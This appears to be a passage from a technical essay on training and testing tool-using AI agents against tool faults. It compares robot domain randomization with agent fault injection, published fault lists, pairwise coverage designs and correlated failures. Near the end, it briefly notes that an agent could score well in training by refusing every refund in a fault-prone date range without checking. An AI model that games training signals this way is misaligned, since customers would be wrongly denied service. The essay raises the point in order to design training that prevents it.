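With automatic ranges, the mean on the real hand rose from 1.4 to 32.0 as the entropy rose from −0.881 to 0.393, which corresponds to ranges about 3.6 times as wide on average. However, the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run after 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days, and the two largest come from longer runs with more computing power.

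Only the large policy and the new policy with fixed ranges can be compared directly, because they had the same training time and the same settings apart from the ranges. On the real hand, the large policy averaged 13.3 successes and the fixed-range policy averaged 2.7. In simulation, the fixed-range policy did slightly better, probably because the test environments were very similar to the ones it had trained on. Its simulated score therefore did not predict its poor performance on the robot.

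The rerun of the 2018 policy shows how quickly a good set of ranges can go out of date. The policy had not changed, but its mean fell from 18.8 to 4.0. Akkaya and colleagues presume that changes to the setup caused the drop. These included extending the rubber on the fingertips to improve the hand's grip. Companies also update the software behind an agent's tools, often without telling users.

Growing the ranges gradually also sped up learning. The team trained other policies from scratch on fixed ranges copied from four stages of automatic training. All took longer to do well in simulated tests than the policy whose ranges grew, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer they took.

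The team disturbed the simulation with randomly generated neural networks to account for physical effects that none of the chosen settings represented. The random pushes used in 2018 served the same purpose.

### Why fault types have no boundary to push outward

Automatic domain randomization works because its settings have an order. A policy that copes with both 0.7 and 1.3 times normal friction will probably cope with normal friction, and the next value to try is a little above 1.3. If the refund agent copes with timeouts and with a renamed field, there is no fault between or just beyond those two, and the developer can't infer from either result whether the agent would notice a price in the wrong currency. Discrete faults can meet the smoothness condition of Theorem 4 only if the real fault is already on the list.

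Some properties of tools are still numeric. The table separates them from the others, using the refund agent.

| What changes | Is there a range to widen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the order search | Yes | A rate of 5% lies between 2% and 10% in difficulty as well as in size |
| Share of orders missing from a search | Yes | The chance that the customer's order is missing rises in proportion |
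| Response time | Partly | Little changes until the wait reaches the time limit, when the call fails |
| Currency of a price | No | 80 dollars and 80 euros are the same number |
| Name of a field | No | "id" is no closer to "order_id" than "ref" is, if the software accepts only exact matches |
| Version of the refund policy | No | The harm depends on which rule the shop has changed |

Varying response time is less useful for language-model agents than for robots. A robot's joints keep moving during a delay, but a language model doesn't run while it waits for a tool. Unless the software reports how long the call took, the model receives the same input whether the response took one second or 29.

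The error rate behaves much more like friction. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, varied the chance that a tool call goes wrong and measured how many of 402 retail tasks an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model completed. The model completed 53.2% when 5% of calls went wrong, 49.0% at 10%, 35.3% at 20% and 21.6% at 40%. A developer could use automatic domain randomization almost unchanged here, starting from the error rate in the shop's logs and raising the upper limit whenever the agent does well enough at that limit.

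NoisyAgent, the training method that Chen, Cai and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Act under Noise*, starts without disturbances and makes training harder as the policy improves, much as was done with the robot hand. For each kind of noise, the software compares the model's success rates on clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, it makes that noise more frequent within an episode and adds it to a larger share of episodes, up to half. But the schedule adjusts only the amount of noise, so a model that handles every level has still trained only on the kinds of noise that the software can produce.

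Developers could also rank fault types by how often the agent fails on each one and introduce the easiest first. This might keep the faster learning that OpenAI's team observed. It would not recreate the boundary test, though, because success on the hardest fault in a list is poor evidence that the agent can handle a fault missing from it.

### Four published lists

Software faults have no natural ranges, so which faults the training distribution covers depends heavily on who wrote the list and what they had in mind. The four lists compared below come from AgentRobustBench, Bench2Robust, NoisyAgent and *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), a method that trains agents on examples of recovery from failed tool calls.

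| List | Number of types | Kinds | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRobustBench, by Zhou and colleagues | 22 | 16 changes to requests, tool names or descriptions; 6 explicit tool errors | GitHub issues and published studies |
| Bench2Robust, by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | 9 | 6 explicit and 3 silent faults | Simulated, not taken from incidents |
| NoisyAgent, by Chen, Cai and colleagues | 4 for tools | Failed, incomplete, misleading and redundant responses | The researchers' analysis of common problems |
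| PALADIN, by Vuddanti and colleagues | 7 classes, with over 55 examples | A mixture of agent mistakes and tool faults | An existing classification, forums, documentation, engineering blogs and surveys |

The total number of fault types is a poor guide to breadth, because it depends on how finely each team divided its list. Zhou and colleagues split one problem, a second tool with the same name as the right one, into five types, while Chen, Cai and colleagues put every error message into a single type. The six AgentRobustBench types that change a tool's response all return explicit errors, so the longest list has no silent tool faults.

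The bug reports behind AgentRobustBench show that a fault can change considerably when researchers turn it into a test. In the LangChain case mentioned earlier, the waiting agent gets no message, but in the benchmark it is told that the call timed out, which is much easier to deal with. Another report describes a search filter with a misleading description, which silently returned every record instead of the ones requested. Zhou and colleagues use it to support a test in which the agent chooses between similarly named tools, which leaves out the silent wrong answer. For three of the six tool errors, the reports concern vLLM or Ollama, programs that run the language model itself. The reports show that failures of roughly these kinds happen, but they are weaker evidence that tools fail in the way the benchmark simulates.

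PALADIN's list has a stranger history. Vuddanti and colleagues credit its seven classes to Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ToolScan*, but that benchmark's own seven classes are different:

- too few calls to finish the task
- a wrong value for an argument
- an invented argument name
- an argument of the wrong type
- the same call repeated
- an invented tool name
- a badly formatted call

All of these are mistakes by the language model. Kokane and colleagues designed their environments to be deterministic and ran each call several times to limit disruption from unreliable servers, thereby trying to remove the faults that PALADIN is meant to handle. PALADIN's version keeps invented tools and arguments but adds classes such as partial execution and invalid output. Its collection of over 55 examples is probably a better guide to real tool faults than the seven classes are. The examples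 printed in the paper include server errors, rate limits, failed network lookups and malformed data, all with an explicit error.

Two lists can contain the same fault but call for opposite responses. If a service rejects the agent's credentials, PALADIN advises checking the key and, if it is missing or invalid, stopping and reporting the problem, because retrying is futile. In AgentRobustBench, the same rejection clears after one call, and a model earns full marks by retrying. Both situations occur in practice, since someone may have revoked the key or the login service may be briefly unavailable. A useful list entry therefore has to include how long the fault lasts and what clears it, as well as the error message.

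### What is missing from the lists

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues compared ten fault lists, including their own. Timeouts and server errors each appear in eight of the lists, while stale data appears only in theirs. The comparison isn't exact. For instance, it marks rate limits and rejected credentials as absent from PALADIN, although PALADIN's printed examples include both. But the lists clearly emphasize faults with error messages, which resembles the bias that Iannillo and colleagues found in bug reports. Failures that come with an error code are easy for people to report and for researchers to copy.

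A list can also include a fault type without producing the version that matters. For example, the old policy page gives a refund limit of 60 days instead of 30, so the agent refunds a 45-day-old order and the shop loses money. Two silent faults in Bench2Robust seem relevant. The stale fault moves a status back in time, such as from "delivered" to "pending", so it does not affect a policy page. The factual error changes a value by 10% to 25%, so an increase would turn the 30-day limit into 33 to about 38 days, and the agent would still correctly refuse the 45-day-old order. An agent could pass every test with these two faults without being tested on a limit wrong enough to cause the bad refund.

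Widening the 25% limit would help in this case, since a 100% error turns 30 into 60. It would not help with a price in the wrong currency, where the number is right but its meaning has changed. It also would not reproduce the service that began dividing every value by 100 when it switched from percentages to decimals. Independent errors from a very wide range could turn 75 into 0.75 once, but they would not change every value by the same factor.

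None of the four lists has a separate entry for such a consistent change of units, or any entry for the misleading timeout that leads to a double refund. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude the timeout case. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns an error has never taken effect, so retrying it is always safe. An agent trained only under that rule could learn to retry after every error, which could refund a customer twice in the real shop.

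Another missing fault type is a tool that does the wrong thing, such as refunding the wrong customer, but returns a response that looks correct. The silent faults in Bench2Robust change only what the agent reads after a call that worked. The equivalent for a robot would be a simulator with noisy cameras but perfect motors.

Broad fault types can include some of these cases. For example, NoisyAgent's misleading responses could contain a wrong currency. Whether they do depends on what the noise-generating program writes, so the name of the type alone doesn't establish that training included that error.

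### Covering combinations of listed faults

A longer list also creates many more combinations to cover, because faults can occur together. If each of the refund agent's four tools can either work normally or have one of the nine faults in Bench2Robust, each tool has ten possible states and the four tools have 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. Each additional tool multiplies the total by ten.

The best reason to think developers can manage this comes from research on ordinary software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) compared failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database by how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each one. For example, if a payment page fails only for customers who have both a gift card and a foreign address,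 the failure requires two conditions.

One or two conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the failures in the medical devices, 93% in the NASA database, 76% in the browser and 70% in the server. With up to three conditions, the shares rose to between 89% and 99%. No failure in the data needed more than six. If agents fail in a similar way, developers can test every pair or every group of three conditions, which takes far fewer tests than trying every combination.

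For the refund agent, 100 episodes are enough to include every pair of states. One way to choose them is to draw a grid with ten rows and ten columns, in which each cell is an episode:

1. Assign each row a state of the order search and each column a state of the policy tool. Every pair of those states now occurs once.
2. Write a state of the refund tool in each cell, so that all ten states appear once in every row and once in every column. Mathematicians call this a Latin square.
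3. Write the states of the email tool in the same cells as a second Latin square, arranged so that no combination of refund and email states occurs twice.

There are six ways to choose two tools out of four, and each choice has 100 pairs of states, which makes 600 pairs. Each episode covers six of them, so covering all 600 takes at least 100 episodes. The grid does it in exactly 100, with each pair appearing once. It isn't obvious that such a grid exists. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the 18th century that two Latin squares of size ten couldn't be arranged in this way, and mathematicians found the first example only in 1959.

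Groups of three are simpler to cover. A developer can number the ten states 0 to 9, run all 1,000 combinations for three of the tools, and put the fourth tool in the state whose number is the last digit of their sum. Those 1,000 episodes include every combination of states for any three of the four tools.

Random draws are less efficient but still practical. If every state is equally likely, 100 random episodes include about 63% of the pairs, and covering all of them takes about 700 episodes on average. The number of episodes needed grows slowly as tools are added. Twenty tools have 10²⁰ combinations, but about 1,000 random episodes would usually include every pair. That is a small number for agent training. Chen, Cai and colleagues run 64 attempts at each of 32 tasks in every training batch, and up to 1,024 of those 2,048 episodes can be noisy.

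This also improves the worst-case guarantee from Lemma 1. If the results depend on the states of all four tools, the chance of drawing the real combination is 1 in 10,000, and the factor in the bound is 10,000. If they depend on only two tools, the chance of drawing the real states of those two is 1 in 100, and the factor falls to 100.

When outcomes have unequal probabilities, some combinations rarely occur. In Bench2Robust, each tool call has a 60% chance of working normally and a 3% chance each of rejected credentials and a changed data format. If the agent calls two tools once each, the chance that the first rejects its credentials and the second has a changed format is 0.03 × 0.03, or about 1 in 1,100. Developers who use such probabilities can add a planned set of combinations to make sure the rare pairs occur.

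The NIST result may not apply fully to agents. Kuhn and colleagues studied conventional programs, which usually do the same thing under the same conditions. A language model may handle a pair of faults well once and badly the next time, so each pair needs several episodes. The order of events can also matter, because a timeout just after the money moves can lead to a second payment, while one before the refund is only a nuisance. Developers can add the timing of a fault as another factor, but this requires more episodes.

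The more basic limit is that these methods combine only the factors and values that someone has listed. If the list includes no tool state in which percentages become decimals, that state will be missing from the 100 planned episodes and from all 10,000 combinations. The NIST data show how many known conditions usually have to coincide to trigger a failure, but not how many conditions are missing from a developer's list.

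Automatic domain randomization has a similar weakness. It rarely tests several settings at their extremes together, because it sets one to its limit and draws the others at random.

### Generating whole tool sets

One way to go beyond a fixed list is to generate the tools. In *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025), Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller present RandomWorld, which creates many tools and tasks. It starts with 73 basic data types, such as month names, hotel ratings and prices. Each type comes with a program that produces random examples and another that recognizes valid ones.

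RandomWorld makes a tool by picking types for the tool's inputs and outputs. A language model then invents a matching name and description and rates how realistic the result is. Only about 11% of candidates pass. When an agent calls the tool, the tool returns a random value of the right type and stores it, so the same request always gets the same answer.

RandomWorld builds tasks in reverse. It first chains tools together so that the output of one call can serve as the input of another, and removes any call that does not contribute to the final answer. A language model then writes an instruction that fits the chain, and another check confirms that a model can reach the answer from that instruction. Sullivan and colleagues made 12,000 environments from 550 generated tools and six calculator tools, and spent about $150 on model use. Agents trained in these environments improved on several tool-use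 benchmarks, and performance rose with the number of tools and tasks.

RandomWorld adds a wide variety of tools, but no faults. Each tool returns the type of data its description specifies, and gives an error only when the agent sends the wrong type of input. Suppose a service renames the field "order_id" to "id". If it also updates its documentation, the agent faces an unfamiliar tool, and practice with hundreds of unfamiliar tools should help. If the documentation still lists "order_id", the tool has a fault that RandomWorld never produces.

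With small changes, the system could produce some faults. Because every output has a known type, it could return a price in place of a rating, or a number in place of the name of a month. With 73 types there are up to 5,256 such substitutions, far more than anyone would list by hand. Many would be absurd, and all would be type errors, so they would not include a wrong value of the correct type, such as a 60-day limit in place of a 30-day limit.

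Silent faults would also be hard to learn from in an environment with random values. RandomWorld's price generator picks any amount between 1 and 5,000, so a wrong price looks as plausible as a right one, and two tools can report different prices for the same headphones even when neither is faulty. An agent can detect a wrong value only if something else in the environment contradicts it. Wrong values are easier to detect in hand-built environments like τ-bench, because their tools share a database.

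### Letting a language model write the faults

Another way to go beyond the list is to have a language model generate the faults. In NoisyAgent, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model alters tool responses during training, starting from the four broad types and filling in the details. In PALADIN, GPT-5 picks an error to suit the task. For a request to find popular products and check some email addresses, it chose a failure in one of the two outside services and explained that the agent should recognize that its own input had not caused the failure.

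A language model that generates faults can read a refund policy and change the one number that affects the refund, or invent a notice that the shop has moved its records to another system. A fixed program with nine faults can do neither. Because the model can in principle write almost any text, it might seem to eliminate the problem of missing faults.

The guarantee in Lemma 1 depends on how likely training is to draw the real fault, so including that fault in the support does not by itself make the bound tight. If the model generates a change from percentages to decimals in one noisy episode out of 5,000, the fault is within the support, but the factor in the bound is at least 5,000. A short list that included the change as one of ten equally likely faults would give a factor of 10.

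When a language model generates the faults, its biases affect how often each type appears, and developers may not notice. Zhou and colleagues needed realistic spelling mistakes for AgentRobustBench, but stronger models tended to correct the text silently or refuse to add errors, so they used the older GPT-4o mini instead. A model that writes tool faults could have similar biases. It was also trained on many of the same forums and bug reports that researchers use for their lists, so it may tend to produce the same timeouts and server errors.

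A developer can measure this before training. The shop could take a fault from its own records, leave it out of the instructions, and ask the model to write 10,000 faults for the same tool. If the real fault never appears, the chance of the model writing it is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would put the factor in Lemma 1 above 3,000. The developer would then know to add that fault by hand.

Faults can also be inconsistent over time. NoisyAgent alters randomly selected tool responses within an episode, so a price may be in the wrong currency in one call and the right one in the next. An agent could learn to handle this by repeating the call, which would not work if a service had permanently changed its units. OpenAI's simulator avoided this by drawing most physical settings once per episode. The equivalent for tools would be to have the language model write a short program at the start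 of each episode and pass every response from the affected tool through it. The same fault would then persist until the episode ended, and developers could save the program, check what it does and give it a known probability in later training.

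## Drawing faults that depend on the task

After listing the faults, developers have to decide when each one should occur. The simplest method is to draw them at random, regardless of what the agent is doing. That works for a block's friction, but a software tool may fail every time on one customer's order and work on all the others. The agent should respond to that differently than to an occasional random timeout.

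### How a typical injector picks a fault

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, prints a short algorithm that is typical of fault injectors for agents. The benchmark has tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program between the agent and its tools handles each call as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Use the number to select a fault, or no fault, from a table of probabilities.
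3. If there is no fault, run the tool and return its result.
4. If the fault is one that a retry can clear, return an error message without running the tool.
5. If it is any other fault, run the tool and return an altered result.

Step 2 does not use the tool's arguments. In the medium settings, 17.5% of calls have a fault and 15% of those faults are stale data. About 2.6% of calls therefore return stale data, whether the agent looks up one pair of headphones or a customer's entire order history. Bench2Robust and NoisyAgent also pick the affected calls at random.

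Many of these draws are harmless. The stale page with the 60-day limit matters only for orders between 31 and 60 days old. Suppose one refund request in ten concerns such an order and the agent reads the policy once per episode. At a rate of 2.6%, the stale page could cause a wrong refund in only about one episode in 380, so the agent would get very little practice with the case that costs the shop money.

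The algorithm makes a new draw for every call, so earlier calls don't affect later ones. Gupta describes one fault, a hard rate limit, as an account suspension that retrying can't clear. This fault appears only in the heaviest settings, where 27.5% of calls have a fault, so the call after a suspension still has a 72.5% chance of working normally. Real rate limits also depend on how many requests the agent has sent, so retrying quickly can make the problem worse, whereas it does no harm in the benchmark.

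These conditions favour simple retrying. With timeouts as the only fault, agents completed 79 of 80 episodes. If each attempt independently has a 17.5% chance of timing out, three consecutive attempts all fail only 0.5% of the time, so retrying would be enough to explain that result. Gupta also compared two agent designs under a mixture of faults. The simpler one recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that the simpler retry logic helped. An agent gains little from working out why a call failed when faults are random, so the comparison may undervalue reflection for faults caused by the request.

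### What triggers real faults

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 833 public discussion threads about confirmed faults in MCP servers, which offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Several of its examples have a specific trigger. The last column of the table gives a similar fault for the refund agent.

| Trigger | Reported case | Refund agent |
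|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | A tool found nothing when a path contained an underscore, although the content existed | The order search finds nothing for customers with an accent in their name |
| Amount of work | A fixed 15-second limit cut off a step that needed longer | The search times out for a business with thousands of orders |
| Value in the data | An empty field, which the interface allowed, broke later code | The refund tool fails on orders with no delivery date |
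| Another component | Two logging plugins shared code, and one plugin's setting overrode the other's | A change to a shared database breaks two tools at once |
| Heavy use | A server did not limit requests in high traffic | Searches fail during a sale |

All of these triggers occur, but nobody seems to have counted how often. Owotogbe and colleagues sort faults by the part of the system that failed, so a category such as timeouts can include both a limit that is too short for large requests and one that any request exceeds when the network is slow. Tool faults make up 23.0% of the threads, data and schema faults 17.6%, and state and configuration faults about 17%. They warn that these counts describe the threads they studied and don't estimate how common each fault is. They had deliberately chosen projects with many fault reports.

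They also surveyed 55 developers of MCP servers, of whom 73% had encountered faults in running tools and 44% had encountered operations that timed out. The faults are familiar to developers, but these percentages don't show how often they occur, because a developer who has seen a fault once counts the same as one who sees it every day.

In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) sorted another 407 issues into five broad categories of fault and recommend, among other things, that developers check configuration. A configuration fault would probably persist after a retry, because repeating a call doesn't correct a wrong setting. Only some configuration faults depend on the request. A wrong database password breaks every search, while a wrong currency setting for one country affects only the customers who live there.

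An agent's own requests can change the error rate too. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests agents in simulated workplace software, with and without a meta-prompt, which is an extra set of instructions. It counts HTTP 400 errors, which mean that the service considers a request invalid. The average rose from 0.01 per run without the meta-prompt to 2.37 with it. The paper suggests that richer prompts led agents to attempt more ambitious calls and get the format wrong. These errors are not faults in the sense used here, because a tool that rejects a malformed call is working correctly. But they would appear alongside real faults in a shop's logs, so a developer who copied the total error rate into a random injector would be treating the agent's own mistakes as random faults.

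### The sensors that OpenAI's team left out

OpenAI's robot-hand team had a similar problem with sensors. The hand had built-in touch and joint sensors, but Andrychowicz and colleagues withheld the readings from the policy because their noise depended on the state of the hand and would have been hard to simulate. For example, each touch sensor measured the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon inside the fingertip. That pressure depended on the force applied, the temperature, the air pressure and the shape of the contact. The simulator could easily determine whether a finger was touching the block, but not what the real sensor would read. The team used a motion-capture system to track the fingertips instead.

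They did simulate one error that depended on the state, because a simple rule described it well enough. Motion capture can lose sight of a marker when something is in the way, so in addition to the random freezes, the simulator froze a marker's position whenever the marker came close to another marker or the object. The policy therefore trained with tracking errors that were more common in some grips than in others.

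Agents can rarely do without a troublesome tool in the same way. A shop could write its 30-day limit into the agent's instructions and remove the policy tool, as long as someone updated the instructions whenever the policy changed. But it could not write every customer's orders into the instructions, and the agent needs the refund tool to move money. So developers have to simulate most of the faults that depend on the request, or leave them out of training.

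### Retries when the request causes the fault

The effect of leaving out these dependencies is easiest to see with retries. Suppose 10% of calls to the order search fail. If attempts fail independently, the probability that three attempts all fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of those failures come from the request itself, such as a name that the search can't handle. Then 5% of requests fail however often the agent repeats them. The other 95% each have about a 5.3% chance of failing on each attempt, which keeps the total at 10%. After three attempts, about 5% of requests still have no answer, 50 times as many as before.

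The difference can be even larger over a whole task. If an agent makes ten different calls and tries each up to three times, about 1% of tasks contain an unanswered call in the independent case. In the mixed case, about 40% do if the troublesome requests are spread at random over all tasks, and as few as 5% do if those requests all belong to the same few customers.

A failed retry is also informative in the mixed case. The next attempt has about a 53% chance of failing after one failure and about 95% after two. After the second failure, the agent should stop repeating the request and try something else, such as searching by order number. With independent faults, the chance stays at 10% however many attempts have failed, so an agent trained on such faults has no reason to change its approach.

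Developers can check their logs for this pattern by comparing the failure rate of immediate retries with that of first attempts. If 10% of first attempts fail but half of the retries do, the faults are not independent. A short outage would also raise the failure rate of retries, so developers should also check whether other requests to the tool succeeded at the time.

### Why a fallback can fail on the same requests

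An agent can also switch to a second tool. How much that helps depends on whether the two tools fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, examines the same question for software. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. But separately written programs may not fail independently, even though hardware parts often do.

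Eckhardt and Lee let θ(x) stand for the share of programs, out of all those that programmers might write for the job, that fail on input x. The chance that two randomly chosen programs fail together then follows in three steps:

1. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). The programs are separate random choices, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that one program fails is E[θ] and the chance that both fail is E[θ²].
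3. By the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the probability that two programs both fail would be only (E[θ])². The variance of θ adds to that probability, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally likely to cause a failure. Teams can work in complete isolation and still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

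For the refund agent, the two programs are the order search and its fallback, and θ(x) is the chance that a search tool fails on request x. The same reasoning applies to retries, so the chance that three attempts on one tool all fail is E[θ³]. The table compares three cases in which each tool fails on 10% of requests overall.

| Chance of failure | Var(θ) | Search and fallback both fail | Three attempts on one tool all fail |
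|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every request | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100% on a twentieth of requests, 5.3% on the rest | 0.043 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% on a tenth of requests, 0% on the rest | 0.09 | 10% | 10% |

In the last case the fallback is useless, although each tool has the same average reliability as in the first.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a voting system would need to bring its failure probability below one in a billion. In their example, each program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough, but their model requires 17. They had no data on how θ varies in real software, so they chose a distribution that seemed plausible, and the size of the difference depends on that choice.

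The formula assumes that the same requests are difficult for both tools. If the tools fail on request x with probabilities θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), the chance that both fail on a random request is E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂). The covariance is probably positive if both tools read the same database. If the main search fails only on old orders and an archive search fails only on recent ones, the covariance is negative and they never fail together. The shop can therefore choose a fallback that works on the requests where the main tool tends to fail. But if the injector draws faults for each tool separately, the agent can't learn in training which fallback is better.

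The same reasoning applies when an agent compares several sources to detect silent faults. Eckhardt and Lee show that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable. On an input where each program has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time. If a shop's website, help page and policy tool all used text from the same outdated document, consulting all three would only make the agent more confident in the wrong limit.

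### Faults that do more harm in some tasks

The discussion so far has covered which requests trigger a fault. In two recent benchmarks, how much harm a fault did once it occurred varied with the task.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon contains long tasks across ordinary software applications. For every task, the team altered the user's message, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the tool descriptions. Each alteration removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, so there were 12 combinations of source and alteration type.

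Relative to unaltered tasks, the average score fell by about 22% on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon, but the main weakness differed. In the five models with detailed results for both benchmarks, changes to the procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, and irrelevant additions were the most harmful type of change. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than any other combination of location and type of change. Individual models' losses also varied by benchmark. Kimi-K3, for example, lost only 2.5% of its score on APEX-Agents but 28.1% on Toolathlon.

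With 25 tasks per benchmark, some of this variation may come from the choice of tasks. On Toolathlon the choice wasn't random, because Xu and colleagues used the tasks for which every run had finished within their computing budget. Only one of the four targets concerns tools, so the results are better evidence that robustness depends on the task than evidence about tool faults.

AgentNoiseBench comes closer to tool faults. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write disturbances, with the same fixed instructions for every agent tested. They report average relative declines of 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-bench and 16.8% on search questions. The first two figures combine disturbed tool responses with disturbed user messages. The results differ for tool responses alone. The scores below are averages of the published results for all the models.

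| Domain | Score without noise | Score with tool noise | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 63.6% | 41.8% | 34% |
| VitaBench, everyday services | 41.4% | 31.8% | 23% |
| Search, multi-step questions | 36.4% | 29.2% | 20% |

Tool noise lowered scores by about 22 percentage points on τ²-bench, compared with 10 on VitaBench and 7 on search. This may be because an agent answering a search question can often find the same fact elsewhere, while a customer's order may be recorded in only one place. For most models, noise in the middle of a task lowered scores more than noise near the beginning or end.

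In both benchmarks the researchers decided where the disturbances would go. Their results show that disturbances have different effects in different tasks, but not that they occur more often in some tasks than in others. A developer needs to know both. Let P(f | x) be the chance that fault f occurs on task x, and L(f, x) the loss in success rate when it does. If at most one fault occurs per task, the average loss is

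E[Σ P(f | x) × L(f, x)], with the sum over faults f and the average over tasks x

A random injector replaces P(f | x) with its average over all tasks. The resulting error is the covariance between P(f | x) and L(f, x) across tasks, summed over the faults.

Suppose half of the shop's requests are complicated and a fault occurs in 10% of all requests. The fault lowers the success rate by 80 percentage points on complicated requests and by 20 on simple ones. Injecting it into a random 10% of requests would lower the overall success rate by 5 points on average. If the real fault occurs in 18% of complicated requests and 2% of simple ones, the true loss is 7.4 points. If those two rates are swapped, it is 2.6 points. A test with random faults can therefore make an agent look either more or less reliable than it is.

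### Whether injected bugs resemble real ones

Software engineers have long used injected bugs to test how well systems tolerate failures. Since at least 2010, Roberto Natella, who co-wrote the taxonomy of MCP faults, has studied whether injected bugs resemble the ones that remain in working software.

A bug that ordinary tests always catch would not survive until release, so engineers learn little from injecting it about the failures they will meet later. In *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) injected over 40,000 bugs into a database system and ran its real test suite 2 million times. They concluded that 15% of the bugs would not realistically have escaped testing. In *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, Natella, Cotroneo and two co-authors (2013) extended the work to three real systems,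 with more than 3.8 million experiments. They found that up to 72% of the injected bugs were unrepresentative by this standard, and proposed an automatic filter to remove them.

Testing an agent's tools tends to remove the bugs that affect every request, so those that remain are more likely to appear only with an unusual input, a large result or a rare combination of settings. A fault that is equally likely on any request is therefore a poor model of a remaining bug. It is a better model of a brief network failure, which the tool's developer could not have prevented by testing.

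Injectors for agents usually replace a tool's response instead of changing its code. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues (2020) investigated how real bugs affect the data a component passes on. They injected more than 10,000 bugs into components of ten C and C++ programs and compared each component's output with its output in a run without the bug. The bug led to wrong data in 31.8% of all experiments and in 55.6% of those in which the program triggered it. These figures imply that about 43% of the bugs were never triggered, which shows how much a bug's effect depends on what the program asks the component to do.

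The wrong data often came without an error code or other warning, and most wrong values differed only slightly from the correct ones. The team concluded that injecting error codes alone is not enough. *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of three software libraries, found that when a buggy component did return an error code, it had almost always corrupted some data as well.

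The evidence from C and C++ libraries conflicts with the rule in ReliabilityBench and Bench2Robust that a call returning a retryable error has changed nothing. It may not fully apply to agents, because these libraries share memory with the program that calls them, while most of an agent's tools only exchange messages with the agent. Many databases can also undo a failed update automatically. But a refund may involve a bank, an order database and an email service, and no single database can undo what happened in all three.

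### Making faults depend on the request

Developers can make faults depend on content with a small change to Gupta's algorithm. The software draws a rule at the start of the episode, such as "the order search returns nothing for names with an accent", instead of drawing a fault at each call. It then applies the same fault to every call that matches the rule. An agent that repeats the search gets the same empty result, but it can still find the order by searching by order number.

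The rule can also refer to something that several tools share. To simulate a database problem, the software would draw the state of the database once and apply it to both the order search and its fallback. To simulate a rate limit, it would count the agent's recent calls. A simulated clock would allow faults that occur only at busy times. None of this requires a language model, but somebody has to think of each rule, so the lists of rules will have the same kinds of gaps as the lists of faults.

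The agent may also learn to infer the fault from the task. Suppose the policy tool returns its old page only when the order is between 31 and 60 days old, since that is when the error matters. The agent could do well in training by refusing every refund in that range without checking anything, but it would then fail in the real shop if the limit changed to 60 days. The training set therefore needs some orders in that range with a correct 60-day policy, and some stale pages where they do no harm. Developers who make harmful cases more common in training must correct for this when estimating how often the agent will fail in use.

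For simulated tools, a more natural method is to put bugs into the code. In a τ-bench tool, for example, a developer could change only a "less than or equal to" in a date check to "less than". The agent would encounter the error only for orders exactly at the limit, usually without a warning. The developer would not need a separate trigger, because the code determines which requests are affected. Natella and Cotroneo's approach suggests discarding any bug that a basic test of the tool detects every time.

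The main drawback is wasted training episodes. If about 43% of the bugs in simple C and C++ programs were never triggered, a large share of episodes might contain no visible fault. Developers could reduce the waste by first running a known correct solution and keeping only bugs that change at least one response, but this would miss bugs that appear only when the agent takes a different route. Code changes also can't reproduce faults from outside the code, such as outages and outdated records.

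A language model can fit a fault to the task without access to the code. In AgentPerturb, one model writes an alteration to suit each task, and another checks that the task is still possible. The model in AgentNoiseBench sees the tool's actual response before changing it. Neither method shows how often such alterations happen in real services. Wang and colleagues selected their noise types from logs of real use, but then optimized the generator's instructions to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent, OpenAI's o3. The resulting test is demanding, but its failure rate is a poor guide to how often agents would fail in ordinary use.

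Replaying recorded incidents is the most direct way to keep the real link between requests and faults. The shop would save each failed call's arguments, response and time, along with the state of the related records, and return the same response when an agent makes the same call in training. This preserves combinations that nobody would have thought to write down, such as a search that fails only for business accounts on the first day of the month.

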